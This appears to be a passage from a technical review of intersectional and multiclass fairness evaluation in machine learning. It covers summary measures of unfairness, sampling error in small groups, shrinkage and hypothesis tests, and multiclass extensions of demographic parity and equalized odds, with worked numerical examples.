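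To judge whether the gain in fairness justified the loss in predictive performance, Chen and colleagues used Fairea, a tool that builds a naive baseline by replacing more and more of a model's decisions with the most common outcome. This makes outcomes more equal across groups but the model less useful. When applied to two attributes, the methods beat this baseline in only 46.9% of cases on average. FairMask did best, with 71.3%. In 18.6% of cases, fairness and predictive performance both got worse.

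### Which groups gain and which lose

A gap between groups can shrink because the worst-off group gains or because the best-off group loses. *Software Fairness Dilemma* distinguishes these cases by tracking each group's rates separately. For the experiment with two attributes, the team divided the people in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit into four intersections and ranked these by how often their members had a favourable label in the training data. The table shows how often each group's selection rate changed significantly across the 84 combinations of seven methods, three datasets and four types of model.

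| Group | Selection rate rises | Selection rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| Most privileged | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
| Least privileged | 57 | 4 |

The least privileged group gained in 68% of the results and the most privileged group lost in 49%. True positive rates followed the same pattern, with the least privileged group's rate rising in 43 results and falling in 4. Its false positive rate rose in 55 results, so the additional people selected include unqualified ones. Of the groups in between, the third mostly gained, while the second was equally likely to gain or lose. A two-group comparison could not show this difference.

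The study calls this pattern zero-sum and contrasts it with earlier work on images and text, where mitigation often made the best-off group worse off without helping the worst-off one. "Zero-sum" is a little too strong, because MirrorFair, the newest of the seven methods, raised the overall selection rate by 0.064 on average, so more people gained a favourable decision than lost one. Also, a third of the 84 results rely on the doubtful sex labels in German Credit.

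The team then applied MirrorFair only to the two less privileged groups and left the original decisions for the other two unchanged. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, this gave the most privileged group a higher selection rate in 8 of 12 tasks and made no significant difference to the two less privileged groups. But the demographic parity gap was significantly larger in 6 tasks and smaller in only one. A benchmark that ranks methods by the gap alone would therefore place ordinary MirrorFair higher, even though it lowers privileged groups' selection rates more without making anyone else better off. However, the restricted version selects more people overall, which a lender with a fixed budget may not be able to afford.

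### The legal and social objection

Lawyers and social theorists may object that dividing people into intersections does not capture what they mean by intersectional discrimination. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that Black women can face discrimination that is more than the sum of racism and sexism. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, make the objection precise. For two attributes with two values each, they define an interaction. With sex and race it is

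Δ = r(Black women) − r(White women) − r(Black men) + r(White men),

where r is the rate of favourable decisions. If Δ is zero, being Black changes the rate by the same amount for women as for men. Kanubala and Valera speak of multiple discrimination when both attributes matter and Δ is zero. They speak of intersectional discrimination when Δ is not zero and neither attribute has an effect by itself, and of compounded discrimination when all three effects are present.

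| Pattern | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Δ | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects add up | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only Black women lose | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four-group example | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the first pattern, women and Black people each face a disadvantage, and Black women face the sum of the two. In the second, only Black women face any disadvantage. The largest gap is 0.5 in both cases, so an auditor who reports only that number cannot tell the two patterns apart.

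Kanubala and Valera write that legal frameworks in the EU and the US often do not recognise an intersectional claim unless the claimant can split it into separate grounds. They cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, in which, on their reading, age and sexual orientation together caused a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone. Likewise, a Black man rejected by the classifier in the four-group example could not point to a gap by sex or by race.

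Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, distinguish multiple from intersectional discrimination in individual cases. They count multiple discrimination when an applicant's treatment fails both a test for race and a separate test for sex. For intersectional discrimination, they run a single test on the crossed attribute. These tests apply the parallel and intersectional formats to one person at a time. By Kanubala and Valera's definitions, however, the crossed test doesn't isolate the interaction, because the sum of two separate effects can also cause a failure.

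To find out what existing measures respond to, Kanubala and Valera generated five artificial loan datasets of 10,000 records, one without bias and the others with a known type of bias. Four measures of intersectional unfairness were correctly near zero on the unbiased data. They were higher for multiple than for intersectional discrimination, and highest for compounded discrimination. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures respond more strongly to effects that add up than to interactions.

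That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A measure's value depends on how much bias one puts into the data, and the experiment has no common scale for making the amounts of the different types equal. It also uses only one random draw for each type. Moreover, under the definitions above, the dataset for intersectional discrimination shows compounded discrimination instead. Sex and race are coded as 0 or 1, so their product is 1 only for Black women, and the bias affects nobody else. As in the second pattern in the table, women as a whole and Black people as a whole therefore also have lower rates.

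The narrower claim, that the measures don't reveal the source of a disparity, is well supported. When Kanubala and Valera strengthened the interaction, all four measures rose steadily, and they rose in the same way when the separate effects grew stronger. The measures therefore detect disparities that come from interactions, but the same value can come from either source.

One reply to the objection is to publish the rate and size of every intersection instead of a single number. Readers can then use the four rates to calculate both the largest gap and Δ, and to see whether only Black women are at a disadvantage. Kanubala and Valera themselves say that existing measures "remain valuable" and want to supplement them. A parallel comparison does not allow these calculations, because the rates for men, women, White people and Black people don't determine the rates for the combinations.

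Whether the four rates show an interaction can depend on the scale. If the rates are 0.8 for White men, 0.4 for White women, 0.4 for Black men and 0.2 for Black women, then Δ is 0.2, but there is no interaction in terms of ratios, since being Black halves the rate for both men and women. The rates also don't explain why a group fares badly. A low rate for Black women could come from the classifier, from biased records or from unequal access to education and income. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal models to separate such sources. In a philosophical critique of algorithms that claim to be intersectionally fair, Kong (2022) argues that removing bias from algorithms is not enough.

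## Summarising unfairness across many groups in one number

K groups have K(K − 1)/2 pairwise gaps for each fairness notion, so the 12 combinations of sex and race in COMPAS give 66. An auditor of a single model can read through 66 numbers, but an experimenter who runs ten methods at five strengths each gets 3,300. To say which method did best, the experimenter needs a summary measure, a formula that turns the results of many groups into one unfairness number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call these formulas meta-metrics and list the ones they found in papers and open-source tools.

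### Six summary measures

Let r_k be the rate of group k (for example, its selection rate), r the rate in the whole population, and r̄ the average of the K group rates, unweighted by group size.

- Largest pairwise gap: max r_k − min r_k.
- Smallest-to-largest ratio: min r_k / max r_k. A perfectly fair model scores 1, so higher is better.
- Largest deviation from the overall rate: max |r_k − r|.
- Sum of deviations: Σ_k |r_k − r|.
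- Variance: Σ_k (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1).
- Mutual information between group and decision: Σ_k Σ_y P(k, y) log[P(k, y) / (P(k)P(y))], where P(k, y) is the share of people who belong to group k and receive decision y.

Mutual information is zero when knowing a person's group doesn't help to predict the decision. For small differences between groups it is close to

Σ_k w_k (r_k − r)² / (2r(1 − r)),

where w_k is group k's share of the population. So it behaves like a variance that counts large groups more, and it rises when favourable decisions are very rare or very common.

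All six measures take their ideal value when a model is perfectly fair, but otherwise they depend on different parts of the data. The largest gap and the ratio depend on only two groups, so a method can improve ten other groups without changing either number. The sum of deviations tends to grow with the number of groups, K, so it is unsuitable for comparing a two-group experiment with a 12-group one unless it is divided by K.

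The ratio can change greatly depending on whether it compares error rates or success rates, while the gap stays the same. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) recommends the ratio and relates it to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which one group's selection rate should be more than 80% of another's. The paper applies the ratio to a model that predicts who passes the bar exam. The model wrongly predicts failure for 0.24% of the Asian women who pass and 6.53% of the Black men who pass, which gives a ratio of 0.036, far below the 80% threshold. It correctly predicts success for 99.8% and 93.5% of the same two groups, which gives a ratio of 0.94, above the threshold. The gap is 0.063 in both cases.

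### Two models that swap rank

Suppose two models each make decisions about four groups of equal size.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 | |
| Largest pairwise gap | 0.30 | 0.25 | Model 2 |
| Smallest-to-largest ratio | 0.50 | 0.375 | Model 1 |
| Largest deviation from the overall rate | 0.225 | 0.125 | Model 2 |
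| Sum of deviations | 0.45 | 0.50 | Model 1 |
| Variance | 0.0225 | 0.0208 | Model 2 |
| Mutual information (natural logarithm) | 0.034 | 0.040 | Model 1 |

Model 1 selects one group at a much lower rate than the others, so it has the larger maximum gap and the larger maximum deviation. In Model 2 every group is 0.125 away from the overall rate, and these four moderate deviations add up to more than Model 1's one large and three small ones. The ratio and mutual information differ for another reason. Model 2 selects far fewer people, and a gap of 0.25 is a bigger relative difference when the higher rate is 0.40 than when it is 0.60. A mitigation method that lowers every group's selection rate can therefore reduce the largest gap while worsening the ratio.

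When Monnier and colleagues tested MIFair against an older baseline, the better method depended on the measure. MIFair did better on mutual information, and the baseline did better on the sum of deviations.

### Unfairness that comes from sampling

Even a perfectly fair model shows gaps on a test set, as in the earlier example of 12 groups of 25 people. To see how these gaps grow with the number of groups, suppose every group's true selection rate is 0.30 and each group has 50 people. The standard error of one group's measured rate is

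σ = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.065.

If the measured rates are roughly normal, the largest pairwise gap is σ times the range of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average range is

d_K = ∫ [1 − Φ(x)^K − (1 − Φ(x))^K] dx,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the integral runs over all x. For two groups this works out to 2/√π ≈ 1.13.

| Groups | Pairwise gaps | d_K | Expected largest gap, d_K × σ |
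|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 28 | 2.85 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 190 | 3.73 | 0.24 |

The model treats everyone alike in all three rows, yet it appears more than three times as unfair with 20 groups as with two. Bringing the expected gap for 20 groups back down to 0.07 would require about 550 people in each group, or 11,000 in total instead of 1,000.

The size of the error also depends on the model's selection rates. If a method lowers every group's true selection rate from 0.30 to 0.10, the expected largest gap among 20 groups falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The method then appears to reduce unfairness, even though the groups' true rates were equal before and after.

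Lum and colleagues show that the problem also affects measures other than the largest gap. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. They spaced the groups' true rates evenly between a lower limit and 0.9, tried several lower limits, and drew each group's measured rate from a binomial distribution. They repeated this 1,000 times per setting and compared the average measured unfairness with the true value.

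The simulation covered six measures: the largest gap, the largest-to-smallest ratio, the largest and the average deviation from the mean, the variance, and an index borrowed from research on economic inequality. All six overstated the true differences, even when all groups had the same true rate. The error grew with the number of groups because each group then had fewer people. An auditor who measures unfairness across 15 age groups and across 40 language groups will therefore tend to find more by language, even if the model is equally fair on both.

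For the variance, Lum and colleagues could derive the size of the error exactly. If σ_k is the standard error of group k's rate, then

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ_k σ_k².

So they subtract an estimate of the last term, estimating each σ_k² as r_k(1 − r_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number of people in group k. In the example with 50 people per group, a fair model has an expected measured variance of 0.0042, and the correction removes almost exactly that amount. They replace negative results with zero, which reintroduces a small upward error when the true variance is close to zero.

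The correction fails when applied unchanged to a bootstrap, the usual way of getting an uncertainty interval. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples people from each group with replacement and recalculates the measure. This adds a second round of sampling error, which almost doubles the sampling variance, from σ_k² to σ_k²(2 − 1/n_k). Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the larger amount in each resample. They tested this with 100 groups and about 5,000 people, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

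| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | All 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 0.8 | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | All 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On the Adult dataset, the correction changes the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier and measured how much its true positive rate varied across five racial groups and across eight age groups, the smallest of which had about 15 people in the test set. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggests a real difference, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The data are therefore insufficient to tell whether the true positive rate really differs between groups.

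The variance is the measure with a simple correction, but Lum and colleagues found no one using it in the fairness literature. For the largest gap, an experimenter can at least simulate a fair model with the actual group sizes and report its gap next to the measured one. Subtracting the simulated gap would overcorrect when true differences are large, because sampling error then adds less to the measured gap.

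### Choosing a measure by the pattern it penalises

Sampling error would disappear with enough data, but Models 1 and 2 would still swap rank. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, treat this as an ethical choice that most researchers make by default, usually by taking the worst disparity. They break the construction of a summary measure into three decisions:

- Comparison: compare each group with every other group, or with the average.
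- Weighting (optional): give more weight to large groups because their rates are more reliable, or to small ones because they are easier to overlook. Pairs of groups that differ in several attributes can also count for more than pairs that differ in one.
- Aggregation: add up the gaps, add up their squares, take the largest, or count the share of gaps above some limit.

Mutual information skips the comparison and works directly on the groups' outcomes.

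To show that these decisions matter, Monnier and colleagues drew up five profiles of true positive rates for four groups. One was perfectly equal, and every measure ranked it first. The other four each ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so the largest pairwise gap was the same for all four. For any two of these four, some pair of measures ranked them in opposite orders. The table gives worked examples of three patterns of this kind.

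| Pattern | Rates | Largest gap | Largest deviation from the mean | Sum of deviations | Pairs more than 0.2 apart | Pairs more than 0.6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group apart | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two blocks | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.60 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Even spread | 0.9, 0.63, 0.37, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.06 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

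If one counts the gaps above a limit, raising that limit from 0.2 to 0.6 is enough to move the even spread from the worst of the three to the best.

The team found that the measures also disagreed on real models. They trained seven standard classifiers on Adult and measured true positive rates for ten groups defined by sex and race. Each classifier was the fairest on at least one measure. A support vector classifier ranked fairest on mutual information and on the largest pairwise gap, but least fair on every measure that counts gaps above a limit. These rankings are weak evidence about which classifier is really fairest, because some groups defined by race and sex in Adult have fewer than 50 people, as Lum and colleagues point out, and the true positive rate uses only the high earners among them.

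The measures also disagree more when there are more groups. Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random profiles and compared how different measures ranked them. The rank correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Random profiles aren't typical of trained models, so the exact figures may not carry over to a benchmark.

They advise deciding which pattern would be worst in the application and choosing a measure that penalises it. The largest deviation from the mean penalises leaving a single group far behind. The sum of deviations from the mean penalises a split into two blocks of groups. The sum of all pairwise gaps, or the share of gaps above a low limit, penalises small differences across all groups. For income prediction on Adult, where the concern might be broad and persistent inequality, they suggest the sum of pairwise gaps in selection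 rates.

Their suggestion for COMPAS is less convincing. They argue that the priority might be to avoid one group facing a much higher risk of wrongful detention, and they propose measuring the share of pairwise gaps above a high limit. But if one group out of K is far from all the others, only K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs exceed the limit, a share of 2/K. With 12 groups that is 17%, while two blocks of six groups that are far apart would score 55%. Making the isolated group's situation worse wouldn't raise the score. The largest gap or the largest deviation fits their concern better.

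Monnier and colleagues want researchers to justify their choice of measure for each application, which is harder in a general benchmark because it has no single application. Researchers who choose after seeing the results can pick the measure on which their own method performs best.

### What the remedies for small groups lose

Suppose a model selects 30% of all applicants but only one of the ten people in a small group. That group's measured selection rate of 0.10 could determine the largest gap reported in the benchmark. The group's true rate might be 0.10, or the low measured rate might be due to chance. Researchers can handle such a group in several ways, but each has a drawback.

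**Minimum group size.** The simplest remedy is to leave out groups below some size or merge them into an "other" category. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes both as common practice. Its test set of 5,000 diabetes patients contains 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and race or ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten people and nearly half have fewer than 25. If groups of fewer than 25 were left out, a mitigation method could perform arbitrarily badly on nearly half of the groups without affecting its score. A minimum size also doesn't solve the sampling problem. Twenty groups of 50 people would all pass a minimum of 25, and a fair model would still show a largest gap of about 0.24.

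In the loan example, the population weighting of Kearns and colleagues made a large gap count for little. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* points out that under this weighting, if the permitted limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, however badly the model treats its members.

For the group of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the selection rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.40 (by Wilson's formula). Such intervals show how uncertain the estimates are, but they don't rank methods by themselves. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* proposes two scores that do. The "optimist" score is the lowest upper confidence limit of any group, and the "pessimist" score is the lowest lower limit. Both assess whether performance is good enough for every group, not whether it is equal across groups.

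Suppose the worst-served group has 25 people and a measured accuracy of 0.60. The optimist's score is 0.76 and the pessimist's is 0.44. With 400 people and the same accuracy, the scores are 0.64 and 0.56. The extra data lowers the optimist's score, which gives a developer a reason not to collect more. In the paper's experiments on public datasets, both scores tended to rise as the data grew, but the models were also becoming more accurate. The pessimist's score can be a problem in a benchmark, because a tiny group can hold down every method's score and hide the differences between methods.

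**Shrinkage.** Another remedy is to pull each group's measured rate towards the average, and to pull harder when the group is small. In the empirical Bayes version that Herlihy and colleagues test, the estimate has the form

r̄ + [τ² / (τ² + σ_k²)] × (r_k − r̄),

where τ² is the estimated variance of the true rates across groups and r̄ is now a weighted average. Take r̄ = 0.30 and τ = 0.10. For the group of ten, σ_k² is 0.30 × 0.70 / 10 = 0.021, so the factor in square brackets is 0.32 and the estimate is about 0.24. If the group was merely unlucky, this is a clear improvement on 0.10. If its true rate really is 0.10, the report shows a shortfall of 0.06 instead of 0.20.

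Herlihy and colleagues drew 20 test sets from the diabetes data and compared the estimates from each with the known rates in the full records. On average, shrinkage methods were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of up to 25 people. Their own method, structured regression, also uses information from groups that share an attribute, such as other women over 80. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

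But borrowing works best when the effects of sex, age and race simply add up. If only one combination is at a disadvantage and it has few members, its estimate will move towards what the separate attributes predict and partly miss the intersectional effect. The largest gap also tends to be too small when calculated from shrunken rates, because they vary less than the true rates, whereas raw rates vary more.

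The smallest-to-largest ratio needs an adjustment of this kind. If 20 groups of ten people all have a true selection rate of 0.30, there is a 44% chance that at least one group will have nobody selected, which makes the ratio zero. Němeček and colleagues mention ratio measures that avoid zero ratios with a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds a few imaginary people to each group before calculating its rate.

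**Hypothesis tests.** The last remedy is to count a disparity only if chance is an unlikely explanation. In the example, a group of ten with a true selection rate of 0.30 would have at most one person selected about 15% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not flag that result.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, test for fairness using a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones. They compared their test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap between each group and everyone else, over 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult. The fixed limit flagged some small groups whose rates were very uncertain, and the verdict for one of these groups flipped in about half of the splits. It also missed some smaller gaps in large groups that the test detected.

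Ferrara and colleagues calculated that when a model rejects 90% of the population, the test cannot find a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the model rejects all of them. An auditor who tests 20 fairly treated groups at the 5% level should also expect one false alarm, and the standard corrections for this require even stronger evidence from each group. When a test finds nothing in a small group, the right conclusion is usually that the sample was too small and equal treatment remains unproven, as Herlihy and colleagues conclude about false negative rates in the diabetes data.

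*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns such tests into a summary measure. Its "significant excess" for a group is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval for the group's gap. An interval from 0.05 to 0.25 counts as 0.05, and one from −0.02 to 0.30 counts as 0 because it contains zero. The measure averages these values over all groups. The paper also introduces a training method, SAFER, that mostly ignores gaps below the significance threshold. On all five datasets tested, SAFER had the lowest prediction error among the methods that could cut the significant excess in half. This is partly because SAFER's training objective approximates the significant excess, while the other methods' objectives do not.

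When German Credit was split into 32 groups, averaging about 16 people each in the training set, almost no gap in true positive rates was significant, even without mitigation. SAFER therefore left the model nearly unchanged and kept its accuracy, while a version without the threshold lost accuracy by correcting gaps that might have been noise. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go uncounted, and SAFER then does not correct it. A benchmark that ranked methods by significant excess would also miss any improvement another method made for such a group.

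## Scores and decisions with more than two classes

All the rates compared so far came from yes-or-no decisions. A model can instead return its score or choose among three or more classes. A method that handles one of these outputs may fail on the other.

### Equal decisions with unequal scores

Suppose a model scores four applicants from each of three groups.

| Group | Scores | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.7 | Mean score |
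|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects half of A and half of B, so demographic parity holds between them. But A's mean score is 0.25 higher than B's, and with a threshold of 0.7 the classifier would select nobody from B. Parity of mean scores doesn't imply parity of decisions either. A and C have the same mean score, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier selects everyone in C and only half of A.

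Defrance and colleagues measure the fairness of soft outputs by comparing mean scores. For a score R between 0 and 1,

E[R | S = A] = ∫₀¹ P(R > t | S = A) dt,

so the gap in mean scores is the gap in selection rates averaged over all possible thresholds t. Positive and negative gaps can cancel. C has the higher selection rate at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 and A has the higher rate from 0.6 to 0.9, which is why their means agree. Parity at every threshold requires the scores to have the same distribution in each group, a much stricter condition. Equal means are enough only if a program draws each decision at random, using the score as the probability of selection.

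Whether the score or the hard decision matters more depends on who makes the final decision. If software applies a fixed threshold and nobody sees the score, only the hard decision affects people. Defrance and colleagues argue that the score may matter more when a human makes the final decision and can consult it, which is especially likely when the stakes are high. A loan officer who ranks the eight applicants from A and B by score and has money for two loans would give both to applicants from A. COMPAS is a real example. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* that the original algorithm gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10, whereas most experiments on the dataset predict only whether someone reoffends. Parity of scores doesn't guarantee parity of decisions, though, since a judge may treat two defendants with the same score differently.

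Methods also differ in the output they try to make fair. Of the ten methods that Defrance and colleagues benchmark, five optimise soft outputs (scores), two optimise hard outputs (decisions), and three only change the training data. Group-specific thresholds, for example, change only the hard outputs. If a lender equalises decisions by using a threshold of 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the scores stay the same, so an experimenter who compares mean scores will see no improvement.

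### One favourable class or every class

An employer who hires, waitlists or rejects applicants needs a classifier with three classes. Suppose it produces these rates:

| | Hired | Waitlisted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With more than two classes, demographic parity can mean parity on one favourable class or on every class. If hiring is the favourable class, the classifier satisfies the first definition exactly. The second requires P(Ŷ = c | S = A) = P(Ŷ = c | S = B) for each class c, but the classifier's probabilities for the two groups differ by 0.3 on two of the three classes.

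Merging classes to get a binary task involves the same choice. Merging the waitlist with hiring gives rates of 0.8 and 0.5, a gap of 0.3. Merging it with rejection gives a rate of 0.3 for both groups, so there is no gap. The right merge depends on what happens to people on the waitlist. If the employer eventually hires one in five of them, the final hiring rates are 0.40 and 0.34. Reporting both merges would preserve all the information, because the share hired and the share at least waitlisted determine all three rates. But a mitigation method that runs on one merged version can correct only the gap in that version.

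Some tasks have no obvious favourable class, so Boubekraoui and colleagues, who extended the exponentiated gradient method to several classes, train for parity on every class. They still designate a positive class for each of their seven multiclass datasets, following earlier studies, and some of the choices are odd. In a dataset on contraception in Indonesia, the positive class is long-term use, which is not the best outcome for every woman. In a dataset on wine, where the type of wine serves as the sensitive attribute, the positive class is a quality rating of 6, although some wines are rated 7.

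Parity on every class ignores any order among the classes. Moving 10% of a group from hired to waitlisted changes the rates by as much as moving 10% from hired to rejected, even though rejection is worse.

### Three versions of equalized odds

Conditions that depend on the true label branch further. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, define three, each of which must hold for every group:

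- Multiclass equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = c | Y = c) is the same for each class c.
- Classwise equalized odds: in addition, P(Ŷ = c | Y ≠ c) is the same for each class c.
- Term-by-term equalized odds: P(Ŷ = c′ | Y = c) is the same for every pair of true label c and prediction c′.

With only two classes, all three criteria reduce to ordinary equalized odds. Multiclass equal opportunity is therefore stricter than binary equal opportunity, which concerns only people whose true label is favourable.

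With three classes they come apart. Suppose a third of each group truly belongs in each class, and the classifier makes these decisions:

| True label | Group A: hired, waitlisted, rejected | Group B: hired, waitlisted, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| Waitlist | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Reject | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

Every class has a correct-prediction rate of 0.6 and a false-prediction rate of 0.2 in both groups, so demographic parity, equal opportunity and classwise equalized odds all hold. But when the classifier fails to hire a qualified person, it waitlists members of group A and rejects members of group B. Term-by-term equalized odds detects this difference, with a gap of 0.4.

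The choice of version affects published numbers. Alghamdi and colleagues report "mean equalized odds", which averages the two classwise gaps and would give this classifier a perfect score. Boubekraoui and colleagues define equalized odds term by term, under which the same classifier is unfair. Putzel and Lee say the choice depends on the application. If a model predicts how many years will pass before someone reoffends, confusing one year with three is worse than confusing two with three, so the rates of specific errors should match across groups. If a university is deciding whether admitted students get a regular place, a scholarship or an honours programme, every outcome is good and equal opportunity may be enough.

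### Counting the constraints

In practice, methods allow each group's rate to differ from the overall rate by a small tolerance, so each rate has two constraints, an upper bound and a lower bound. In Alghamdi and colleagues' formulation, demographic parity has one rate for each combination of group and class, which gives 2 × groups × classes constraints. Term-by-term equalized odds has one rate for each combination of group, true label and prediction, which gives 2 × groups × classes².

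| Setting | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 2 classes | 8 | 16 |
| 8 groups, 2 classes | 32 | 64 |
| 8 groups, 5 classes | 80 | 400 |

For 8 groups and 5 classes, the earlier formula for exact parity, (K − 1)(C − 1), gives only 28 independent equations. Allowing a tolerance adds constraints because it turns each equation into two inequalities and makes some redundant conditions necessary. If four of a group's five class rates match the overall rates exactly, the fifth must match too, but if those four are each within 0.01 of the overall rate, the fifth can be off by up to 0.04.

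A rate can't be too high and too low at once, so one signed multiplier can cover both its upper and lower limits. A method therefore needs 40 multipliers for demographic parity and 200, rather than 400, for equalized odds. The amount of data is a harder limit, because equalized odds requires rates for each of the 40 combinations of group and true label, and a dataset of 2,000 people has an average of only 50 per combination.

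### From thresholds to adjusted class scores

For two classes, the most accurate classifier within a given demographic parity gap sets a separate threshold for each group. This works because the two class probabilities add up to one, so a single number ranks everybody from least to most likely to be selected. There is no such ranking with three classes, such as hire, waitlist and reject, and a threshold for hiring doesn't determine whether the people below it are waitlisted or rejected. Setting a threshold for each class doesn't solve this, because somebody with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would belong to no class if all the thresholds were 0.45, and to two classes if they were 0.30.

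The number of classes seems to have limited methods more than the number of groups did. Alghamdi and colleagues compared the implementations of ten earlier methods. Seven accepted more than two groups, but only two accepted more than two classes. Another method's developers said it could be applied to multiclass tasks but reported only binary tests.

**Shifting the scores.** An ordinary multiclass classifier chooses the class with the highest probability. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, proved that for two groups and demographic parity on every class, the optimal fair classifier does the same after adding or subtracting a constant from each probability. It chooses the class k that maximises

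π_s p_k(x, s) − s β_k,

where s is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, π_s is the group's share of the population, p_k is the probability of class k, and β_k is the adjustment for that class.

To correct the employer's rates, the waitlist must become less likely for group A and rejection less likely for group B. If the groups are of equal size, setting β to 0.02 for the waitlist and −0.02 for rejection shifts each of those two scores by 0.04. A person with probabilities of 0.25 for hiring, 0.40 for the waitlist and 0.35 for rejection would then have scores of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.39 in group A and be rejected. In group B, the person's scores would be 0.25, 0.44 and 0.31, and the person would be waitlisted. As with group-specific thresholds, two people with identical probabilities can receive different decisions.

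With two classes, the classifier chooses class 1 when π_s p₁ − s β₁ is at least π_s p₀ − s β₀. Substituting p₀ = 1 − p₁ and rearranging gives

p₁ ≥ 1/2 + s(β₁ − β₀)/(2π_s),

the group threshold from the binary setting. Group thresholds are thus a special case of shifted class scores.

Denis and colleagues first train any model that estimates class probabilities. They then find the shifts using separate data that includes each person's features and group, but doesn't need the true label. However poor the probability estimates are, the expected fairness violation exceeds the chosen limit by at most a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of these extra records. The data must be separate because, when they reused the training data in a simulation, the supposedly fair classifier could be less fair than the untreated one. The method also requires each person's group at decision time.

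**Changing labels with a linear program.** Putzel and Lee extended the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues from two classes to any number. Like the original, their Blackbox method uses only the predicted classes, the true labels and the groups, so it needs no access to the model's internals. For each group, it learns the probability of replacing each predicted class with each other class. The expected error and the fairness conditions are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the best ones.

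For the employer, one solution is to change 30% of group A's waitlist predictions to rejections and 30% of group B's rejections to waitlist predictions. Both groups then have rates of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. The program must randomly select which predictions to change. Each of these predictions has a 70% chance of staying the same, so if the program always chose the more likely option, it would change nothing and the original gap would remain. Putzel and Lee warn about this problem.

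The number of probabilities to learn is groups × classes², and the estimates can be unreliable on small datasets. The team tested term-by-term equalized odds on four datasets with two groups each. The table gives the average gap between the groups' rates, first when the program used all the data and then on records held out from it.

| Dataset | Records | Classes | Gap before | Gap after, same data | Gap after, held-out data | Accuracy, held-out data |
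|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 22,406 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 88% → 83% |
| Parkinson's | 5,875 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 93% → 82% |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 74% → 61% |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 78% → 41% |

On held-out data, Blackbox reduced the gap only on the largest dataset. This matters when other papers use it as a baseline. Boubekraoui and colleagues, for example, evaluate their method on seven multiclass datasets, six of which have fewer than 6,500 records, so a poor result for Blackbox on those six is partly due to their small size.

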